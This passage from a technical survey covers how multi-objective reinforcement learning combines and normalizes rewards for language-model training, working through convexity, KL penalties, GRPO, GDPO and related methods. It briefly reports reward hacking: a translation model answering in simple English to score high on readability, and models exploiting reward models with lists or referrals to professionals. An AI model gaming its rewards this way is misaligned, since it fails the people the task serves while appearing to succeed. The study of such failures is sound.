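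Missing eight of the treasures is a problem only if the submarine must follow one fixed route. If it may choose its route at random and only average rewards matter, a random mix of the other routes does better than any of those eight, so the weighted sum should not select them.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example in which no weighted sum selects the policy the user wants. A spaceship delivers cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a faster route with pirates, or an instantaneous teleporter that fails 15% of the time. The user wants the shortest average time that still gives at least an 88% chance of success. Among the nine deterministic policies, the best is to fly past the pirates on the way out and take the safe route home, which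 succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

Yet a random mix of two other policies beats it on both objectives. The first, teleporting out and taking the safe route home, succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units on average. The second, taking the safe route both ways, always succeeds and takes 22. Choosing the first with probability 0.65 and otherwise the second gives a 90.25% success rate and an average time of 13.2 units. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that such variable behaviour may be unacceptable, and that many users would prefer the consistency of a deterministic policy.

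Choosing at random between the ship's two plans before each trip can produce any average between their results. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead produce a stationary policy, which chooses each action using probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lu, Herman and Yu proved that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Researchers had long believed that this set could have dents. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, random policies, and one discount factor shared by all objectives.

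One of their two proofs uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The proof has three steps.

1. The value vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure, because each visit to a state and action contributes a fixed reward vector:

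$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

2. The average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. A table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when the visits to each state match the arrivals there, from the starting distribution μ and from other states:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

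These equations are linear, so if two tables satisfy them, their average does too. The policy behind the averaged table takes action a in state s with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. (In a state with no visits, any choice will do.)

3. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore averages their value vectors, and the result belongs to an available policy. The same holds for any other proportions, so the set of value vectors is convex.

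In each state, the policy in the second step takes a weighted average of the two original policies' action probabilities, with more weight on the policy that visits that state more often.

Because the set of available value vectors is convex, every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal under some weighted sum. No available vector is better than a Pareto-optimal one on every objective, so the available set doesn't overlap the region of vectors that would be. That region is also convex, and two convex sets that don't overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary, which here passes through the Pareto-optimal vector. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives the weights under which that vector scores highest. None of the weights can be negative, because the region of better vectors extends without limit along every objective. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues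 (2024) prove a stronger result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The set of available value vectors is then a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and strictly positive weights are enough to make every Pareto-optimal policy a maximizer.

### Why training still lands on the corners

Lu, Herman and Yu illustrate both the theorem and its practical limits with two states and two actions, here called x and y. In state 1, x earns (1, 5) and y earns (5, 1). In state 2, x earns (10, 1) and y earns (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of staying where it is or moving to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that starts in state 1 makes 1.5 discounted visits to state 1 and 0.5 to state 2, which gives these value vectors:

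| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value vector | Weight on objective 1 for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| x | x | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| y | x | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| y | y | (10, 2.5) | none |

The last policy is like response c. None of the other three policies dominates it, but a random policy does. That policy chooses x 40% of the time in state 1 and every time in state 2, which gives (10.1, 4.4).

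Suppose the designers want something between the second and third policies, such as (9.5, 5), which the agent gets by choosing x half the time in state 1 and always in state 2. This policy is Pareto-optimal and, consistent with the theorem, optimal under equal weights. But with a weight of 0.49 on the first objective, the algorithm returns (6.5, 8), and with a weight of 0.51 it returns (12.5, 2). At exactly 0.5, all the policies on the edge between those two corners tie at 7.25, so the algorithm may return any of them.

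Lu, Herman and Yu name two obstacles, both present in this example. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms favor deterministic policies, which can only reach the corners, while almost all Pareto-optimal value vectors need a random policy. Second, the weights give poor control over which policy is selected, because nearly every choice of weights leads to a corner and the rest leave a tie. Qiu and colleagues also object to ties, so they prefer a form of Chebyshev scalarization, which can single out a point on a flat face.

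The remedy that Lu, Herman and Yu propose keeps the weighted sum and adds a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent receives

$$\tilde{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) = \mathbf{R}(s,a) + \alpha\, f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where α sets the strength of the bonus, **1** adds the same amount to every objective, and f is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities. Strong concavity means that f curves downward everywhere by at least some minimum amount, so an average of two different distributions always earns more than the average of their bonuses. The usual choice is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain.

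With the bonus, only one policy can be optimal for any given set of positive weights, because if two different policies were, a policy between them would earn a larger bonus and beat both. The flat faces of the front become curved, and the best value vector moves smoothly along the front as the weights change. Lu, Herman and Yu prove that varying the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal point of the altered problem. A small α keeps these points close to the original front but leaves sharper bends, where the outcome is still sensitive to the weights.

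The CAPQL algorithm uses this idea to train one network on many weightings. In tests on four simulated robots, with five runs per robot and ten random weightings at each evaluation, it earned a higher average weighted reward than two earlier methods without the bonus. On the one-legged Hopper, raising α made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 final performance fell. These scores measure how well the agent does under given weights, so the evidence on coverage comes from the two-state problem. There, the method without a bonus fluctuated between corners, while CAPQL with α at 0.5 learned a nearly perfect map from weights to values.

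### A KL penalty has the same effect

Developers who train language models with a KL penalty already have such a bonus. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where y is a response and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the training goal gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

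The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. If the reference model gives all n responses equal probability, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy of π, so the penalty is, up to a constant, an entropy bonus with α equal to β. With any other reference model, the penalty still breaks ties, but it pulls the policy towards that model instead of towards equal probabilities.

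The next table applies the formula to the three responses, with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1. Some rows add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.52, 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
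| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Without the penalty, the policy would always choose a in every row but the first, where a and b would tie. With it, the designers can adjust the mix of a and b by changing the weights. If they need average safety of at least 0.4 and otherwise want as much helpfulness as possible, weights of 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.48 for safety give them helpfulness of 0.57. The true optimum is 0.6, from a mix of 60% a and 40% b, so the penalty lowers helpfulness by about 0.03. Most of the useful range still lies between a helpfulness weight of 0.5 and one of 0.6, so a team that tries weights in steps of 0.1 would miss it.

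Although c now appears, the weights never favor it. With a weight of w on helpfulness, its share is

$$\pi^*(c) = \frac{e^{0.4/\beta}}{e^{w/\beta} + e^{(1-w)/\beta} + e^{0.4/\beta}}$$

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

$$e^{w/\beta} + e^{(1-w)/\beta} \;\ge\; 2e^{0.5/\beta} \;>\; 2e^{0.4/\beta}$$

The other two terms in the denominator add up to more than twice c's term for every w and β, so the share of c always stays below one third, its share in the reference model. For a given β, the share is largest at equal weights. Raising β brings it closer to one third only by weakening the effect of the rewards, and lowering β pushes it toward zero.

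This bound depends on the reference model being uniform. If the reference model instead gives c 90% of the time and a and b 5% each, training with equal weights and a β of 0.1 lowers c only to 77%. Whatever the weights, training reduces the probability of c relative to whichever of a and b scores higher, by a factor of at least $e^{0.1/\beta}$, or about 2.7 here. If a trained model gives many cautious partial answers, they may therefore be left over from the reference model rather than produced by the reward weights.

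### Do fixed weights "provably" miss part of the front?

The failure of weighted sums on nonconvex fronts is now a standard argument against fixed weights in language-model training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and use this to argue for changing the weights during training. The claim is correct for nonconvex fronts, by the sliding-line argument, but it matters for a language model only if the model's front is nonconvex. That depends on which policies are considered.

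If only deterministic policies count, the front can have dents and the claim holds. One good reason to insist on such policies, which Grand-Clément (2026) gives in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare. A language model becomes deterministic when the software always picks the most probable token. The same limit applies when designers judge single responses, as under ESR. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vector Policy Optimization* that a Pareto-optimal response need not be supported. They train a model to write several answers at once and score each set by its best answer under randomly drawn weights. Even with this method, adding c to a set that contains a and b doesn't help, because the average score stays at 0.75.

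Averaging over many prompts makes the dents smaller. A deterministic model that answers 500 risky questions in full and refuses 500 similar ones averages (0.5, 0.5), which again dominates giving c every time. Real prompts also differ in how much helpfulness is lost by refusing, so a single weighting may lead the model to answer some and refuse others. A small change in the weights then changes the response to a few prompts rather than all of them.

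The claim is false if all stochastic policies are allowed. A model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses. Its attainable value vectors are all the weighted averages of those responses' reward vectors, so they form a convex set. Fixed weights may still fail to single out a point on a flat face of this set, but a KL penalty largely solves that problem.

The remaining possibility is that the network can't represent every random policy. Lu, Wang and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that the mapping from a model's parameters to its objectives is highly nonlinear and nonconvex. Nonlinearity isn't enough to show this, because a network with a separate parameter for the log-probability of each response is also nonlinear, yet it can come as close as desired to any random policy. For this explanation to hold, the set of policies the network can represent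 must also lack some of the mixes.

A deliberately tiny network shows that this can happen. Suppose it has one parameter, θ, and gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to

$$e^{10\theta}, \qquad e^{-10\theta}, \qquad e^{5}$$

The network gives a 99% of the time at θ = 1, b 99% of the time at θ = −1, and c 99% of the time at θ = 0. No setting produces an even mix of a and b without c. As θ rises from 0, helpfulness goes up and safety goes down, so the policy at θ = 0 is Pareto-optimal among those the network can represent. But no choice of weights makes it the highest-scoring policy. Average helpfulness and safety add up to 1 minus a fifth of c's share, so every setting scores less than the larger of the two weights. Training therefore pushes θ towards one extreme or the other.

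Whether large language models have gaps like this is an empirical question. A model that assigns a separate probability to every token in every context could in principle produce any mix of responses to a single prompt. Limits would have to come from sharing parameters across many prompts. A nonlinear mapping can also trap training at a poor solution even when the network could represent a better one.

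The experiments by Lu, Wang and colleagues don't establish a gap. In one comparison, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with weights of 0.5 on accuracy, 0.25 on conciseness and 0.25 on clarity. The fixed-weight run averaged 83.2% accuracy, 701 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.962. A run that raised the reward whenever a new checkpoint extended the front averaged 85.0% accuracy, 619 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.970.

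If one policy earns more of every reward than another, it also has a higher weighted sum under any positive weights. So if these averages reflect the training rewards, the fixed-weight run had not yet maximized its own objective, and a non-convex front can't explain why it fell short. This version of the method also multiplies the total reward by a common factor, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. The comparison may show that one run trained better than the other, but it doesn't show that fixed weights exclude part of the front.

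A team that finds a gap can fill it by training one model for each of two weightings and sending each request to one of them at random. The average rewards then lie on the straight line between the two models' value vectors, at whatever point the team chooses, even if neither network could reach that point alone. The team has to run two models, though, and two users who ask the same question may get very different answers.

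## Putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them

In the three-response example, helpfulness and safety both run from 0 to 1, so they count equally when their weights are equal. Real rewards rarely share a scale. Suppose that, among a model's responses to one prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3, safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and both rewards have a weight of 1. Scoring one standard deviation above average adds 3 points to the weighted sum for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, so helpfulness has six times the influence.

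If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the total has a standard deviation of 3.04, and its correlation is 0.99 with helpfulness and 0.16 with safety. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general version for GRPO. In a large group, the correlation between reward k and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(R_j, R_k)}{\sigma_k\, \sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

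where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward k and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the total. The covariances can make matters worse. If helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.5, safety's correlation with the advantage is −0.36. Training then tends to reinforce the less safe responses, even though safety has a positive weight.

Ichihara and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability reward varied more in the run for which they plotted the spreads. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on the plain sum raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language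 model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

The spread of a reward model's scores is a poor measure of how much its objective matters. Scores trained on comparisons are in units of log-odds, so a wide spread mostly means that the model predicts the judges' choices confidently. Two random responses typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 3, that gap corresponds to a 99% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. If it is 0.5, the chance is 67%. Adding politeness and safety scores with equal weights will therefore favor politeness if judges agree about politeness but disagree about safety.

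The scores also have an arbitrary offset. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this offset can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect training on a weighted sum, because GRPO subtracts the group average, and with a KL penalty the offset cancels out of the formula for the best policy. But offsets do affect thresholds, nonlinear transforms and any spread in scores measured across prompts.

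### Fixed rescaling and reference outputs

The simplest way to put rewards on a common scale is to multiply each by a constant, for instance to make every reward run from 0 to 1. This only changes the reward weights, so everything true of weighted sums still applies. However, a reward's range is a poor guide to its spread. A reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) when a fraction p of responses succeed. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for GRPO groups, this is at most 0.5. It drops to about 0.33 when one response in 8 succeeds and 0.12 when one in 64 succeeds. Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed range.

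A team can instead measure each reward's spread on outputs from the reference model. Before training, it samples several responses to each of many prompts and scores them with every reward. It then divides each reward by its standard deviation on those samples throughout training. If two rewards have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, giving each scaled reward a weight of 1 is the same as giving the original rewards weights of 1/3 and 2. The team is still maximizing a weighted sum of the original rewards because these weights stay fixed during training.

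The team should subtract each prompt's average before computing the standard deviation. Otherwise, arbitrary differences between the prompts' averages count as spread. If safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2, the overall standard deviation is 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 0.5 would leave safety with less than half its intended influence.

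Even a correct standardization assumes that a typical difference on one objective is worth as much as a typical difference on the other. If the reference model rarely gives an unsafe response, its safety scores will be close together, and dividing by their small spread may mostly magnify the reward model's errors. Standardization puts the rewards in comparable units, but the designers still have to decide how much each objective matters.

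### Why a sum of log-sigmoids behaves like "and"

Wang and colleagues change the shape of the rewards as well as their scale. They compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt, whose score is $r_0$, and replace the reward r with

$$u = \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_0)}}$$

The fraction is the reward model's estimated probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference. Subtracting $r_0$ removes the prompt's arbitrary offset.

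The logarithm follows from one definition of the goal, which is a model that responds as the reference model would if it gave only good responses. A response is good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)$. Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$ makes the probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)}$. The two match when $u(y) = \log P(\text{good} \mid y)$. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the preference for good responses, and a larger $\beta$ weakens it.

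With several objectives, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent once the prompt and response are given, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Adding the transformed rewards therefore rewards a response for being good on the first objective and the second and so on. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses:

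| Chance of beating the reference on A, on B | Sum of raw scores | Chance of beating both | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| 0.45, 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

The two responses tie on their raw scores, measured from the references. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the transformed scores make the balanced response 1.8 times as likely as the lopsided one.

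This behaviour follows from the slope of the transform. The slope is 1 − P, where P is the chance of beating the reference, so an extra point of raw reward raises u by almost a full point for a poor response and by almost nothing for an excellent one. Raising P from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10 with the raw reward but by only 1.01 with the transformed one. The transform also weakens the incentive to seek extreme scores, where a reward model is least reliable.

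The transformed sum is a nonlinear utility applied to each response, so it can favor responses that no weighted sum selects. If the scores in the three-response example stand for probabilities of being good, the transformed sum ranks responses by the product of helpfulness and safety, which favors c.

Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights and use the reference scores to set priorities. A low reference makes an objective easy to satisfy, so training soon shifts to the others. A very high reference makes the transform nearly linear, so it has almost no effect. When training for harmlessness alone, they used the scores of canned refusals as references. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. When they combined the two objectives, they used lower references, for instance the median.

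The researchers tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and several strengths of KL penalty, and compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. They used a larger reward model to measure how often a response beat the starting model's median on both objectives, and the transformed sum did better throughout. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 samples, so easier optimization can't fully explain the gain. In runs with a single reward, the transform made the model less likely to exploit the reward models by answering in lists or telling users to consult a professional.

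The test measured success on both objectives, which is the method's aim, so it doesn't show that designers with a linear preference should use it. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share some of their errors. In a test on helpfulness alone, centering the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without centering made results worse. A team that uses the transform therefore needs a sensible reference for every prompt.

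### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

GRPO also normalizes rewards, but only after adding them. Liu and colleagues show that this can hide how much better one response is than another. In their example, each group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another, where the better response meets both objectives. GRPO's normalization gives both groups the same pair of values.

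| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Each reward normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, because doubling the gap between the totals also doubles their standard deviation. (The figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1.) The last column is their remedy, GDPO. It computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds these, with weights if some objectives matter more:

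$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step subtracts the average of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same separate normalization four months earlier. In their translation task, it raised the Llama model's readability slightly, to 0.69, without hurting accuracy, and the judge now preferred the model's translations 69% of the time. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) also uses separate normalization for a model that identifies aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in images.

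Producing more distinct advantages than GRPO isn't always an improvement, although Liu and colleagues count it in GDPO's favor. For example, when three responses have rewards of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's are zero too, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue that GDPO recovers a signal that GRPO misses, but the advantages should be zero, because designers who chose equal weights are indifferent between these responses.

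The main experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. Each run had 100 steps with four responses per question, and the results are averages over five runs on a public tool-calling benchmark:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
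| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% is striking because dropping the standard deviation changes only how much each question counts, not the balance between the two rewards within a question. If four responses are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO divides that small difference by the standard deviation, which scales it up to the size of a correctness difference. Without the division, the format advantage can't exceed 1, while differences in correctness can reach 6. The few questions from which the model could learn format were probably outweighed by the rest.

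The table doesn't show how much of GDPO's gain comes from correcting this mismatch in range, since none of the runs simply divided the correctness reward by 6. But GDPO also helped when each reward was either 0 or 1. In a mathematics experiment with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on a competition test, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and 6.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 10.8%.

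### The weights now depend on the prompt

Separate normalization has a cost, which a rearrangement of the GDPO formula makes visible. For a prompt x,

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\, r_{k,i} \;-\; \text{constant}$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to x. The constant is the same for every response in the group. The effective weight on reward k is therefore $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, which varies from prompt to prompt and changes as the model learns. The final batch step divides everything by a common number and can't undo this. GDPO doesn't maximize any fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

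Suppose the designers choose weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both rewards are 0 or 1, and the group has 64 responses. On a risky prompt where half the responses are helpful and half are safe, both standard deviations are 0.5, so the ratio of the weights stays at 7 to 3. On a harmless prompt where half are helpful and all but one are safe, the standard deviation of safety falls to 0.124. Dividing each weight by its reward's standard deviation then gives effective weights of 1.4 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. A safe but useless response now scores higher than a helpful one with a safety reward of 0, although the designers' weights would rank them the other way. Safety gets the most weight on prompts where it is barely a concern and where a single low score may well be a mistake.

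Multiplying a reward by a constant before normalizing it has no effect, because its standard deviation grows by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues present this as an advantage, since nobody has to tune the scales. But normalization also cancels any reward weights applied beforehand, so the weights must multiply the normalized advantages instead.

For rewards that are 0 or 1, one can work out what is being maximized instead. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study GRPO with a single such reward. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the expected update in a large group is

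$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. GRPO therefore maximizes the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. Adding up the rewards, GDPO before its batch step maximizes the average of

$$\sum_k w_k \cdot 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p_k(x)}$$

The slope of this curve is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, so a small gain on an almost mastered objective counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. Gains also count for more when the success rate is near zero.

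Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer such a curve to the plain success rate, but they note that with one reward and a sufficiently flexible model, both have the same best policy. This isn't guaranteed when rewards conflict, because the effective weights then determine which objective the policy favors.

Ordinary GRPO has a milder form of the problem. It divides the total by one number per prompt, which preserves the ratio between the rewards but gives more weight to prompts whose totals vary little. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove what *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes as a bias related to question difficulty. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that, for a reward of 0 or 1, training then maximizes the plain average success rate. The division can also distort what a model learns. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models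 trained to predict the probabilities of random outcomes became extremely overconfident under GRPO but were well calibrated without the division.

A team that wants to maximize the weighted sum it wrote down can divide each reward by one fixed standard deviation, measured on reference outputs, and skip the separate division for each prompt. If the updates vary too much in size, it can divide all the advantages in a batch by a single number. The tool-calling run that ended with 0% correct format didn't test this combination, because its correctness reward still had a much wider range.

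### Correlated rewards

Rewards often overlap. A program has to run before it can pass its tests, so a reward for running and a reward for passing partly measure the same thing. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of the total reward is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. GRPO's denominator therefore responds to correlations, but rewards with large scales dominate it. In one of their examples with three rewards, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlation coefficients $\rho_{kl}$:

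$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

With two identical rewards, the numerator doubles and the denominator is 2, so the result is the same as with one reward. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the denominator is about 1.4.

The numerator is the ordinary weighted sum, so the designers' weights keep their ratio on every prompt. But CorrGRPO doesn't fix the six-to-one problem, because a reward with a large spread still dominates that sum. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling a reward changes the advantages. The method also still lets two copies of one reward count double against a third.

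Conflicting rewards can bring the denominator to zero. Suppose a group contains responses a and b in equal numbers, and the rewards have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Helpfulness and safety are then perfectly opposed, and the four correlations add up to zero. The published code adds one millionth under the square root, so the denominator is 0.001 and the advantages are +200 and −200, whereas GRPO would give +1 and −1. The method needs a higher floor on the denominator when objectives compete.

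The reported results are mostly good. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen coding model on a weighted sum of seven rewards, and CorrGRPO had the best average pass rate at every size. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. In tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO on all three models tested, but by only one to three examples on the main test set, which has just 71 tool-calling examples. On a security benchmark that also counts useful work, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% with CorrGRPO, 31.4% with GRPO and 42.0% with no training. Adding the new denominator to GDPO's batch step lowered the average coding score slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%.

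Because CorrGRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same factor, it can't improve the balance between rewards within a prompt. Its gains must come from changing how much each prompt counts or how large the updates are.

### Rewards that are nearly mastered

A model may learn an easy objective, such as the required format, within a few dozen steps and keep improving at a harder one, such as mathematics, for thousands. In a plain weighted sum, the format reward then loses its influence, because a reward that is the same for every response has no effect on the advantages. Normalizing each reward separately restores that influence whenever even one response gets the format wrong. If seven of eight responses have the right format, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.6, however well it solved the problem.

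Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of such rewards. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalizes each reward separately as GDPO does, but multiplies its weight by a factor that depends on how close the reward is to its maximum:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets the strength of the correction (it isn't a discount factor). With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. With γ = 1, a format reward averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward averaging 0.4 keeps 60%.

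This can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. Suppose a response has a weighted advantage of +1.2 for format and −0.8 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get +0.4 and makes the response more likely. With the same averages of 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, the sum becomes negative when γ exceeds about 0.16, so training makes the response less likely.

The formula also suggests a natural value for γ when rewards are 0 or 1. If every prompt has about the same success rate p, and p is close to 1, the standard deviation is roughly √(1 − p). The effective weight is then about

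$$\frac{w_k\,(1-p)^{\gamma}}{\sqrt{1-p}} = w_k\,(1-p)^{\gamma - 1/2}$$

A γ of 0.5 cancels the inflation that separate normalization causes and restores the weight the designers chose. Smaller values leave some of the inflation, and larger ones shrink the objective's weight towards zero as the model gets better at it. The experiments used values on both sides of 0.5, from 0.25 to 1.

With Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, SA-MRPO gave higher mathematical accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. The largest gain was from 11.5% to 16.5% on a competition test. The model exceeded its length limit more often in 10 of the 15, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. A comparison with two or three runs per method used a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length:

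| Training | Average accuracy on four tests | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

GRPO and GDPO shortened the answers but made them much less accurate. SA-MRPO avoided that loss of accuracy but saved fewer tokens than GDPO, so designers who care a lot about brevity might still prefer GDPO. In programming tasks, the pass rate rose on three of four benchmarks, and the share of programs that crashed also rose on three of the four.

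Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that a reward may be unable to improve further even when its average is below the maximum. If the reward is noisy or some prompts can't be solved, the average may stall at, say, 0.6, and the method will keep treating the reward as if it could improve. The method also requires each reward's minimum and maximum, which reward models trained on comparisons lack. A team could instead use the probability of beating a reference response, which always lies between 0 and 1.

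## Choosing the reward weights

Once the rewards are on a common scale, teams can set the weights by hand, search for the values that score best on a benchmark, fit them to rankings of responses, train a network to pick them for each prompt, or infer them from users' choices. These methods need very different data, and the resulting weights reflect different people's preferences.

### Setting weights by hand

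Two reward designs give an idea of typical settings. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about conversations with several speakers, and *SVR* (2026) trains one to check and revise its own answers to math problems.

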